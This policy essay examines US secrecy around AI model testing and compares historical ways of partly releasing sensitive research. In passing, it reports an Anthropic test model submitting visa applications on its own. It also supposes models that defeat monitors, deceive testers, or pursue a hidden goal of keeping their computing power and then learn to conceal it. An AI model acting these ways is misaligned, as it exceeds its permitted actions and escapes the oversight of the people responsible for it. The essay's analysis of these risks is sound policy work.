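On June 9 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this account, which relied on unnamed sources. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

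CAISI could continue testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so rivalry between agencies may also have contributed. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

Despite the halt, CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. The assessment revealed little about American systems. A similar report on an American model with its safeguards removed would be harder to publish, because the company that owns the model lent it in confidence and because foreign spies might learn from the results that it was worth stealing.

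Even CAISI's reports on Chinese models became less complete. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study whether such models repeated Communist Party talking points or censored their answers, and to publish the results as appropriate. In the August letter from Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Ro Khanna wrote that CAISI had reportedly dropped this subject from its latest evaluations. The security concerns behind the June instruction don't explain this change very well, since a list of a chatbot's evasive answers about Chinese politics is unlikely to help a hacker.

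Turnover in CAISI's leadership might explain part of it. The administration removed Collin Burns four days after he became CAISI's head in April. Burns had led the 2022 lie-detector study and later worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. Khanna asked the Commerce Department to explain by September 1 why CAISI had lost two leaders, why officials had blocked its reports and why it had removed documents about its agreements with companies.

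### The case for publishing and the case for secrecy

Budd had raised the matter in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He argued that published evaluations help later researchers, because AI companies work with many outside groups to measure their models and look for weaknesses. Public reports on DeepSeek had also warned American businesses away from unsafe models and shown how far Chinese developers lagged behind American ones.

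Budd supports a large role for the NSA. He wrote that the country couldn't ignore the risk of foreign states stealing AI technology, hiding malicious instructions in the text that models read, or corrupting their training data. He asked for CAISI to work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible", which would still allow much of it to be kept secret. His best examples concern Chinese models, so they are weaker support for publishing tests of an unreleased American model, where the developer can fix a flaw before anyone else gets access.

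The administration hasn't set out its case for secrecy in one place, but its officials' explanations fit together reasonably well. The models are powerful enough to be dangerous if misused. Criminals who read a report that one of them could reliably break into a certain kind of network would know which model to try to misuse, and that they had little time before defenders repaired the networks. Secrecy also protects the benchmark, since a developer that knew the threshold could adjust a model to score just below it.

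Secrecy may also be needed to get the companies to cooperate. Participation is voluntary, and a company has to lend the government a model worth billions of dollars, sometimes without safeguards. In return, the executive order promises confidentiality and protection for intellectual property. In *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026), Cairncross warns against overregulating AI and urges closer collaboration with industry to counter China. An administration that prefers cooperation to regulation has to worry about losing the companies' trust.

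These arguments make a good case for hiding test questions, a model's unfixed weaknesses and a company's trade secrets, but give little reason to hide the rules of the process. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made this distinction in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). He accepted there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

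### The withheld framework

The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but declined to describe it. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The next day, officials went over the framework with executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Some attendees felt they had received little guidance on how it would work. Mitchell reports that it didn't yet cover open-weight models, though officials were considering adding them. Defenders of the secrecy told her that the document concerned national security and was still evolving. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release the framework publicly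 "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued them on September 1. In its complaint, the group says it is seeking the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the way the government decides who gets access, but not the classified benchmark or the thresholds for covered models. The group also wanted records on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the executive order created to collect and fix software vulnerabilities.

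The demand for publication had unusually broad support. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, wrote to Trump (ARI 2026). They accepted that officials might have to withhold parts of the framework, but argued that its standards, requirements and structure should be public. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller developers.

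In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month. But on October 30 the government refused to release anything. In its letter, it listed 30 records totaling 60 pages and said it couldn't reasonably separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the list.

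| Record | Pages | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | National security (Exemption 1), another statute (3), internal deliberation and legal advice (5) |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice (5) |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model, dated June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security (1), another statute (3), confidential business information (4) |

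The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the messages about trusted partners. Officials say the names came from confidential lists of the AI companies' customers. If the names were public, foreign spies would also learn which organizations had early access to a powerful hacking tool, and some of those organizations would be easier to break into than the AI company. But secrecy makes it impossible to check whether officials chose the partners for their importance to national security or for their political connections.

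The grounds for withholding the framework are less clear. Exemption 1 protects only properly classified information, but the official had described the framework as unclassified in August. Either the official was wrong, or someone classified it later. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document after the public has asked for it, if a senior official takes part in the decision. In its letter, the government says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which is difficult to judge without knowing what the seven pages contain. If they include a threshold that officials want to hide, the government could presumably black out the number and release the rest.

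The other statute is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to tell the government about cyber threats and shields what they share from disclosure. The act fits the messages better than the framework, since the government wrote the framework. A judge could read the documents in private and decide whether each exemption applies. When Bot Mutiny published its summary on November 6, it had found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

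This dispute concerns a procedure, but something similar could easily happen with alignment research. If a national AI program had a rule for deciding which safety results were publishable, officials could withhold the rule as well as the results. Researchers outside the program could not then tell whether the program had found nothing worth publishing or had classified an important finding.

### The industry accord and the Super Intelligence Force

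On September 29, while the lawsuit was going on, Trump and executives of companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new name for AI. Unlike the June order, the accord covers alignment. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that a company should have:

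- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, during training and after release, and keep it from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company acts on them.

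The reports described here stay inside the company. An auditor who found that a model had been deceiving its monitors would tell the board, and the company could then publish the finding, pass it to the government or keep it to itself. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and good practices, which could spread some knowledge among competing companies. A company that didn't take part might have to wait for the standards to appear.

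Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord therefore adds a duty to check alignment, but it neither makes the results more secret nor gives the public a new way to learn them.

The administration wants to hear about accidents. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that this started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology, ending in mid-February 2027. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk that covers cybersecurity, the biological and other dual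 uses of AI, and "model control and accountability", which overlaps with alignment.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders of the task force had already warned companies that week that they wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate repairs after an incident. The first case they took up involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Defense Undersecretary Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to alert the government early to breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The October meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, so for now companies' main reason to heed the task force's warning is their wish to stay on good terms with the government.

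An early-warning system could be very useful for alignment. If three companies reported that their models had recently learned to defeat the same kind of monitor, officials would see a pattern that no single company could. How officials treated the reports would determine whether other developers heard about it. Michael works for the Defense Department, and Jay Clayton, the task force's chair, is director of national intelligence, so both are used to keeping this sort of information secret. The government could classify its own analysis of the pattern, but it would have much more trouble stopping a company from publishing an account of its own accident.

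### Who learns what

The largest AI companies learn the most from these arrangements. They have seen the framework, can ask whether a model is covered, and may receive the government's assessment of it. They also find out which trusted partners will get early access. But they don't necessarily learn how a competitor's model did on the same test, so if the government finds the same flaw in two companies' models, each company may think only its own model has it. Smaller companies, and developers who release their models openly, know less about what the government expects.

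Members of Congress had to make decisions about GOLD EAGLE without seeing its terms, which the administration hadn't disclosed. The clearinghouse relied on legal protections for companies that share information, and a senior official had said that it would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. The protections were due to expire on September 30. When Protect Democracy sued, the House and Senate had passed different bills, only one of which extended them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, criticized the decision to keep the framework from the public. A few members with access to classified material might learn about the benchmark, but like Senator Wyden, they would have difficulty telling colleagues or outside experts what worried them.

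Independent researchers have lost a source of evidence about American models, and they can't tell which risks the government already tests for. Protect Democracy's complaint cites the attack on Hugging Face as its example. Once OpenAI and METR published their reports, other evaluators could start designing tests for the same failure. But they didn't know whether the government's framework covered such behavior, or whether the safeguards they were developing duplicated or conflicted with the framework's requirements.

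Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention American allies, so they have no guaranteed place in the system. Britain still learns a good deal through UK AISI, which worked with CAISI on Kimi K3 and studied Claude Mythos 5 with Anthropic's help. A country without such an institute would have to rely on public reports. Even Britain's position depends partly on the goodwill of American companies, which could become more cautious about sharing a model with foreign evaluators if the NSA had classified its findings on that model.

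China cannot read the benchmark or the thresholds unless it steals them. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal computer systems could become a target if they collect sensitive details about many companies' models. Chinese developers can still read whatever CAISI publishes about their own models. Moonshot's engineers, for example, received a free assessment of Kimi K3, while independent American researchers did not get a similar report on the American models in the classified tests.

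## Arrangements between full secrecy and full publication

The US government has not published a rule for deciding which results of its classified AI tests outsiders may see. In 1945 it had to write such a rule for research on the atomic bomb. Since then governments, companies and scientists have tried several ways of releasing some of the research in a sensitive field, and some would suit alignment research better than others.

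### Release by guide

Manhattan Project officials began planning in early 1944 for when they would have to tell the public about the bomb. They thought that releasing some information would make the rest easier to protect. Henry Smyth, the Princeton physicist who wrote the official account, later explained their reasoning in an article for the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. So many people had worked on the project that complete secrecy was impossible, but an official report would limit what anyone else could reveal.

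Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to General Groves, drew up the rules for the report. As *Security Classification of Information* recounts, a fact had to meet at least one condition in each of three groups:

- It was important for understanding the project as a whole, or it was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
- Competent scientists generally knew it already, or they could guess it from public knowledge and the fact that the project had succeeded.
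- It had no real bearing on making bombs, or a group of 15 scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

The test of what 15 scientists could discover would adapt well to AI. A program could ask whether a small university group with openly available models could find an alignment method within, say, six months. Most general tools would pass, but findings about the program's own model would not. Officials could run this test by giving an outside team the problem and seeing how far it got.

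The Smyth Report came out within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, with President Truman's approval. Its main failure was that Soviet planners found it so useful. Officials also waited until the book edition to remove a sentence about an unforeseen effect that had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors from working. Anyone who compared that edition with the first printing could see that the sentence mattered. A program that edits a safety case after publishing it would likewise draw attention to what it removed.

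The report didn't satisfy the project's scientists, who wanted to publish their own work. In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman for a general policy, and Tolman assembled a committee of prominent project scientists, including Oppenheimer. The committee doubted that hiding scientific information could strengthen the country in the long term. It accepted that close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that such control "would weaken us disastrously for the future".

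John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who became a senior reviewer, described the resulting system in *Physics Today* in 1950. The committee sorted topics into three classes. Class I, for immediate release, covered basic science and nearly all medical research. Class II covered knowledge that was valuable to the country but also useful for making nuclear material or weapons, and its release would depend on international events. Class III, including weapon designs and stockpile size, would stay secret until the threat of atomic war had really diminished.

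For alignment research, Class I might contain general tools for looking inside models. Dual-use training methods would go in Class II, and unfixed weaknesses in a military model would go in Class III. A weakness may need to stay secret only until somebody fixes it, so a good guide would let results change class quickly.

Scientists made most of the decisions. The director of the laboratory that produced a document checked it first, then a specialist reviewer compared it with the guide, and a central office made the final decision. OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, an Energy Department history, puts the output by the end of 1946 at about 500 documents, which many outside scientists dismissed as insignificant. In 1947 about 120 reviewers recommended releasing more than 1,000 of some 1,200 documents. In 1949 the figure reached 1,250, and laboratories and contractors released 60 percent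 of those without going through the central office.

Releasing whole fields took longer. The committee recommended it for a few carefully chosen areas in January 1946, but the Atomic Energy Commission didn't officially recognize unclassified areas of research until September 1948. Manley blamed a "panicky attitude" toward anything connected with the atom. The Army also blocked any fact the guide didn't specifically list as unclassified, until the scientists complained.

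The system worked worst for articles written for the public. A technical paper followed a clear route, but an employee's general article about the hydrogen bomb, even one that used no secrets, might need comments from a dozen offices, the commissioners, Congress, the military and finally the president. Manley called this "the obstacle course". In an AI program, a paper on detecting deception would probably take the technical route, while an essay by the same researcher arguing that the program was moving too fast would face the longer series of reviews.

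### Opening a whole field

A government that decides to release an entire subject does not need to review documents one at a time. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began secret research on controlled nuclear fusion, hoping to generate electricity. Britain and the United States approved a joint declassification guide for the research in January 1958, and that September the three countries showed each other much of their work at a UN conference in Geneva.

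Magnetic fusion, which uses magnets to hold hot gas in place, was relatively easy to open because nobody was close to a working reactor and the machines weren't much use as weapons. Governments were more careful about laser fusion, in which lasers squeeze a pellet of fuel, because the physics is closer to that of a hydrogen bomb. American officials were still revising the secrecy rules for laser fusion in 1974.

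Publication didn't make fusion scientists believe each other's results. In 1968 Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet program, reported that a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak had heated its gas to around 10 million degrees, far hotter than Western machines of that kind had reached. Many Western physicists suspected a mistake, because the Soviet team had inferred the temperature indirectly and a small number of very fast electrons could have skewed the estimate.

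Artsimovich invited the British to measure the temperature of the gas themselves. In 1969 a small team from the Culham laboratory took several tons of equipment to the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, where Soviet scientists had also worked on the bomb. The team fired a laser through the gas and measured the light scattered by its electrons, which spreads over a wider range of wavelengths when the gas is hotter. The measurements confirmed the Soviet claim, and *Nature* published them that November. Princeton soon converted its main fusion machine into a tokamak.

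The British team had its own instrument and access to the tokamak, and it needed no secret designs. Foreign researchers might similarly be able to check a claim that an AI model is safe by running their own tests on the developer's computers, without copying the weights. But unlike a tokamak, a model might detect the test and behave differently. The Soviet scientists also expected the measurement to support their claims, whereas a program that doubted its own safety case might not invite outside testers.

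### Review before publication

Governments can also ask outside researchers to show them papers before publishing. Academic cryptography grew quickly in the 1970s, and the NSA feared that published work would help other countries protect their messages or attack American ones. In early 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended that authors voluntarily send the NSA their manuscripts. The agency could suggest changes or ask them not to publish. An advisory committee would hear disagreements, but authors would make the final decision.

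Most of the group hoped that a voluntary arrangement would prevent legislation. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. He had experienced compulsory secrecy himself, because in 1978 the government put a secrecy order on his patent application for an encryption device and lifted it within months.

Some researchers took part, others ignored the system, and open cryptography kept growing. The limits of voluntary review became clear in 1989, when the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Someone with a copy gave it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. The government took no action against him.

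Such a review can take only weeks, and it may catch a detail that the author didn't know was dangerous. It would suit a university researcher who had accidentally found a way around a military model's safeguards. But the reviewers often can't explain their objection without revealing a secret, and even asking an author to remove a particular paragraph hints at the secret. For this reason, the Atomic Energy Commission refused to comment on articles by people without access to secrets.

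Voluntary review also doesn't release anything from inside a secret program. It may even widen the knowledge gap between the program and outside researchers, because the program gets early access to their work without sharing its own.

### Letting outsiders study the models

Under Daniel Kokotajlo's compromise, the public would know what the most capable systems could do, and outside scientists would study the latest models, but the weights would stay secure. This would let more people look for signs of misalignment without giving a rival the finished system.

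Outside researchers would need more than chat access to search a model thoroughly for hidden goals. They would have to record its activations and perhaps retrain copies of it. The program could run their code on its own computers and return only the results. This would still carry some risk, since a clever series of experiments might reveal how the model works, and staff would have to check the results before releasing them.

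The compromise also conflicts with the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which it is dangerous for teams to know how close each one is to winning. Kokotajlo would publish that information. He thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can. If he's wrong, a program could give outside scientists the same access but tell the public less about capabilities. The public would then have to trust the scientists to raise the alarm.

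Nobody has tried Kokotajlo's arrangement in a national program. METR's visit to OpenAI shows that a company can allow part of it at short notice, though on the company's terms.

Publishing a safety case with details removed is less demanding for the program. Readers can examine the reasoning, and the program decides what to cut. When Anthropic did this with its sabotage report, METR could read the missing passages and say publicly whether they mattered. In a classified program, a reviewer like METR would need a clearance and official permission to criticize the cuts publicly. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell whether a cut protected a trade secret or hid the weakest step in the argument.

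Cleared reviewers who publish only a verdict, as in the Skipjack review, would give outsiders even less to examine.

### Paying for open research

A government can also pay for alignment research outside the secret program and let the researchers publish. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The project offered computing power and grants of up to £1 million. New money from OpenAI, Microsoft and others had increased the fund to £27 million by February 2026. That month, UK AISI announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries.

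The Alignment Project funds research in machine learning and in fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Its funders choose the projects, but the researchers mostly work at universities and other institutions that publish their work normally. No official has to approve each result for release, which avoids the delays of the Tolman system.

The sums are small. £27 million is well under a quarter of the maximum value of one of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI companies. The grants also can't give researchers access to a secret model, so their methods may fail on systems more capable than the ones they studied. If the program discovered such a failure and classified it, taxpayers might keep funding work on methods the government already knew had failed.

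An American version would need a written promise of openness at the start, because neither Executive Order 13526 nor Directive 189 guarantees that government-funded research will stay open.

### Publishing with an outside panel's assessment

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published several results on lattice cryptography that an AI model had helped to find. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given position can be extremely hard, and cryptographers have used this difficulty to build codes that they hope will resist quantum computers. New American standards for this "post-quantum" cryptography rely on lattices with extra structure, which makes them more efficient but might also help attackers.

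Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, and also showed them to the US government. The panel published its own statement the same day as the papers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the most important result was a new quantum attack on some structured lattices. If n is the size of each structured part and the number of parts stays fixed, the computation the attack needs grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n. That is much slower than exponential growth, so making the parts bigger would add less security than experts had believed.

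However, the attack is useless in practice. The standards keep n at 256 and add parts to increase security. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest version. A rival therefore gained an idea to improve on but no way to read anyone's messages. CIRG expected somebody to improve the attack soon and advised governments and companies to keep adopting the new standards.

An independent assessment available from the first day probably prevented some panic, but not all. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes a backlash from security experts who thought the announcement overstated the danger of a theoretical attack. CIRG also asked AI companies to share what they had tried, how much effort they had spent and which systems had resisted. Alignment researchers could use the same kind of information, because a test that finds no deception is more reassuring when readers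 know how hard the testers looked.

Anthropic had followed a similar procedure in July with an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a future digital signature standard. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the company consulted outside academics, sent advance copies to government and industry, and coordinated publication with HAWK's developers.

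Throughout, the company decided what to publish and whom to consult. Two weeks is also very short for checking difficult mathematics, which is presumably why the panel called its assessment initial. An alignment panel might need longer because it would have to repeat experiments on a large model instead of reading proofs.

### Warning the public without the details

Two days after the lattice papers appeared, American agencies warned that AI companies had made other discoveries, which affected cryptography already in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" but didn't name the affected systems. The NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Amazon, Apple, Google and five other technology companies backed the call, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption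 Threat*.

Britain confirmed the discovery the next day. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of its National Cyber Security Centre, said his agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He wouldn't identify the algorithms.

Two companies also kept the secret. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported them to the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They agreed with officials, who would otherwise have struggled to force them to suppress research they had funded themselves.

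There is a good case for this decision. Replacing the cryptography in millions of devices takes years, and until then anyone who knew the method might be able to read private messages or forge signatures. Users can protect themselves without the details by adopting the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027.

The secret may not last, though, because two companies made the discoveries separately. Outsiders also began guessing immediately. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, by the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), describes how one cryptographer inferred from the algorithms the NSA wanted operators to remove that the problem might be an attack on a common type of elliptic-curve encryption. Another expert, Bruce Schneier, wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was broken. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity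 experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have promised to keep quiet and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. The people best able to correct a false rumor therefore can't do it. He also fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that take important systems offline.

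This arrangement would suit only a few alignment findings. If a program found a reliable way to take over a model that hospitals and power companies used, it could tell them to install a new version and explain later. But the program couldn't usefully announce that a popular test for deception has failed without saying which one. A replacement test may not exist, and other developers need the details to start looking for one.

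### One method under each arrangement

Suppose a team in a national AI program invents a way to find hidden goals in a model. The team trains copies of the model to pursue planted goals, records how the activations change, and looks for similar patterns in the original. In trials on open models, the method finds 80 percent of planted goals. When the team tries it on the program's secret model, it finds a goal that nobody planted, which is to keep the model's access to computing power. The team also discovers that the method misses goals that a model pursues only when it works in a language other than English.

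There are now three things to release or withhold: the recipe, the finding about the secret model, and the blind spot. The table shows what would probably happen to each. The times are rough guesses, informed by the cases above.

| Arrangement | Who sees it | When | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full classification | Cleared staff with a need to know | At once; the public waits ten years by default | Nothing, unless it steals or rediscovers the method |
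| Release by guide | Everyone sees the recipe | Months, or years if the guide doesn't cover it | The recipe |
| Declassified field | Everyone sees all three | As soon as the team writes them up | All three, but not the weights |
| Voluntary review | Everyone, if a university team finds the recipe independently | After a few weeks of review | The recipe, perhaps without some details |
| Kokotajlo's compromise | Outside scientists see all three; the public hears about the model's abilities | Within weeks | Knowledge of the program's progress, and whatever the scientists publish |
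| Edited safety case | Everyone sees a summary | Before the next major step in the project | The knowledge that such a method works |
| Cleared reviewers | A few experts; the public sees their verdict | Weeks, or most of a year if they need clearances | Very little |
| Open grants | Everyone, if a grantee finds the recipe independently | When the grantee publishes | The recipe, but nothing about the secret model |
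| Outside panel, then publication | The panel first, then everyone | Two weeks to a few months | The recipe and an expert opinion of it |
| Warning without details | The program and a few partners; the public hears that a problem exists | Days to months | A hint about where to look |

The recipe is the easiest part to release. It would help a rival find faults in its own models without directly making them more capable, though the rival might use what it learned to train them better. An outside panel could quickly check the recipe on open models, which is where the 80 percent figure comes from.

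Deciding whether to publish the blind spot is harder. Other developers need to know about it, or they will trust the method too much. But publishing it might help a saboteur hide a goal in a developer's training data, and future models might learn about it from the internet. The program could first tell other developers in confidence, then publish once somebody had extended the method to more languages, or by a set deadline if nobody had.

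Officials would most want to hide the finding about the secret model, which opponents of the program would most want to read. An edited safety case could report that the model had tried to keep its computing power and that the team had retrained it, without describing the training. Outsiders would then know to look for the same tendency in other models. They would need access to the model itself, as the British physicists had to the tokamak, to judge whether retraining had removed the goal or merely taught the model to hide it.

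### Whether officials would release anything

All these arrangements depend on somebody deciding to release research, and officials usually have stronger reasons to withhold it. An official who approves a paper that helps China may lose their job, but probably nobody will ever connect an accident in another laboratory to a withheld paper that would have prevented it.

Some reasons for secrecy have nothing to do with security. In 1947 and 1948, Atomic Energy Commission officials kept documents about the Manhattan Project's radiation experiments on people classified because they feared lawsuits, bad publicity and "administrative embarrassment". Officials in a program that had caught its own model deceiving its testers would have similar fears. Executive Order 13526 prohibits classifying information to hide embarrassments, but outsiders can't easily enforce that rule when they don't know a document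 exists.

Soghoian sees the same bias in the government's process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws it has found, and he doubts that the process covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. People without access to classified information also can't tell whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses the AI companies reported.

Nuclear history also offers encouraging evidence that rules can make release routine. In 1947, reviewers recommended releasing most of the documents they saw. They were scientists who valued publication, and they had a guide that protected them from blame if they followed it. The Atomic Energy Commission then let laboratory directors release papers in listed fields themselves. Approval rates may overstate how open the system was, because laboratories presumably didn't submit papers they expected to be rejected.

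How much gets released also depends on how the rules are worded. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission could release restricted information only if this wouldn't adversely affect national security. Almost any scientific fact might help an adversary a little, so it was hard to be sure that a release met this standard. Under the 1954 Act, the Commission could release information if this didn't create an "undue risk", so officials could accept a small risk.

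In 1950, the Commission judged borderline cases by asking whether releasing information would help the American program more than a potential enemy's. That test would work badly for alignment research. If a safety method helped China avoid an accident that would also have harmed Americans, the help to China would count against releasing the method. A better test would be whether release would reduce the total risk to Americans, including the risk from a rival's mistakes.

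*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* concedes that government agencies won't publish their alignment methods voluntarily. It proposes an independent authority, modeled on NIST, with the technical expertise to decide what counts as an alignment improvement and the legal power to require publication. NIST is an odd model for this because it belongs to the Commerce Department, as does CAISI, which officials told to stop publishing in June 2026. NIST's December 3 statement on the cryptographic discoveries named no algorithms. An authority that could overrule a national AI program would need security clearances, access to the program's results, and members whom the president couldn't easily dismiss.

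Congress could also set a deadline for objections. If the program hadn't given a specific reason to withhold an alignment result within, say, 60 days, the researchers could publish it. Officials would then have to do some work to keep a result secret. They could object to everything, so an independent reviewer would have to check the objections, and the program would have to report how many it made.

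Urgent warnings would need a faster route than these arrangements. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up to send urgent warnings to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Any government official could write a message, and the NSA transmitted it to everyone on the list at the same time. A program could add foreign safety institutes to such a list for alignment emergencies. It would have to agree with them in advance on what the warnings could contain, because few officials would want to declassify a warning to another country on their own authority in under an hour.
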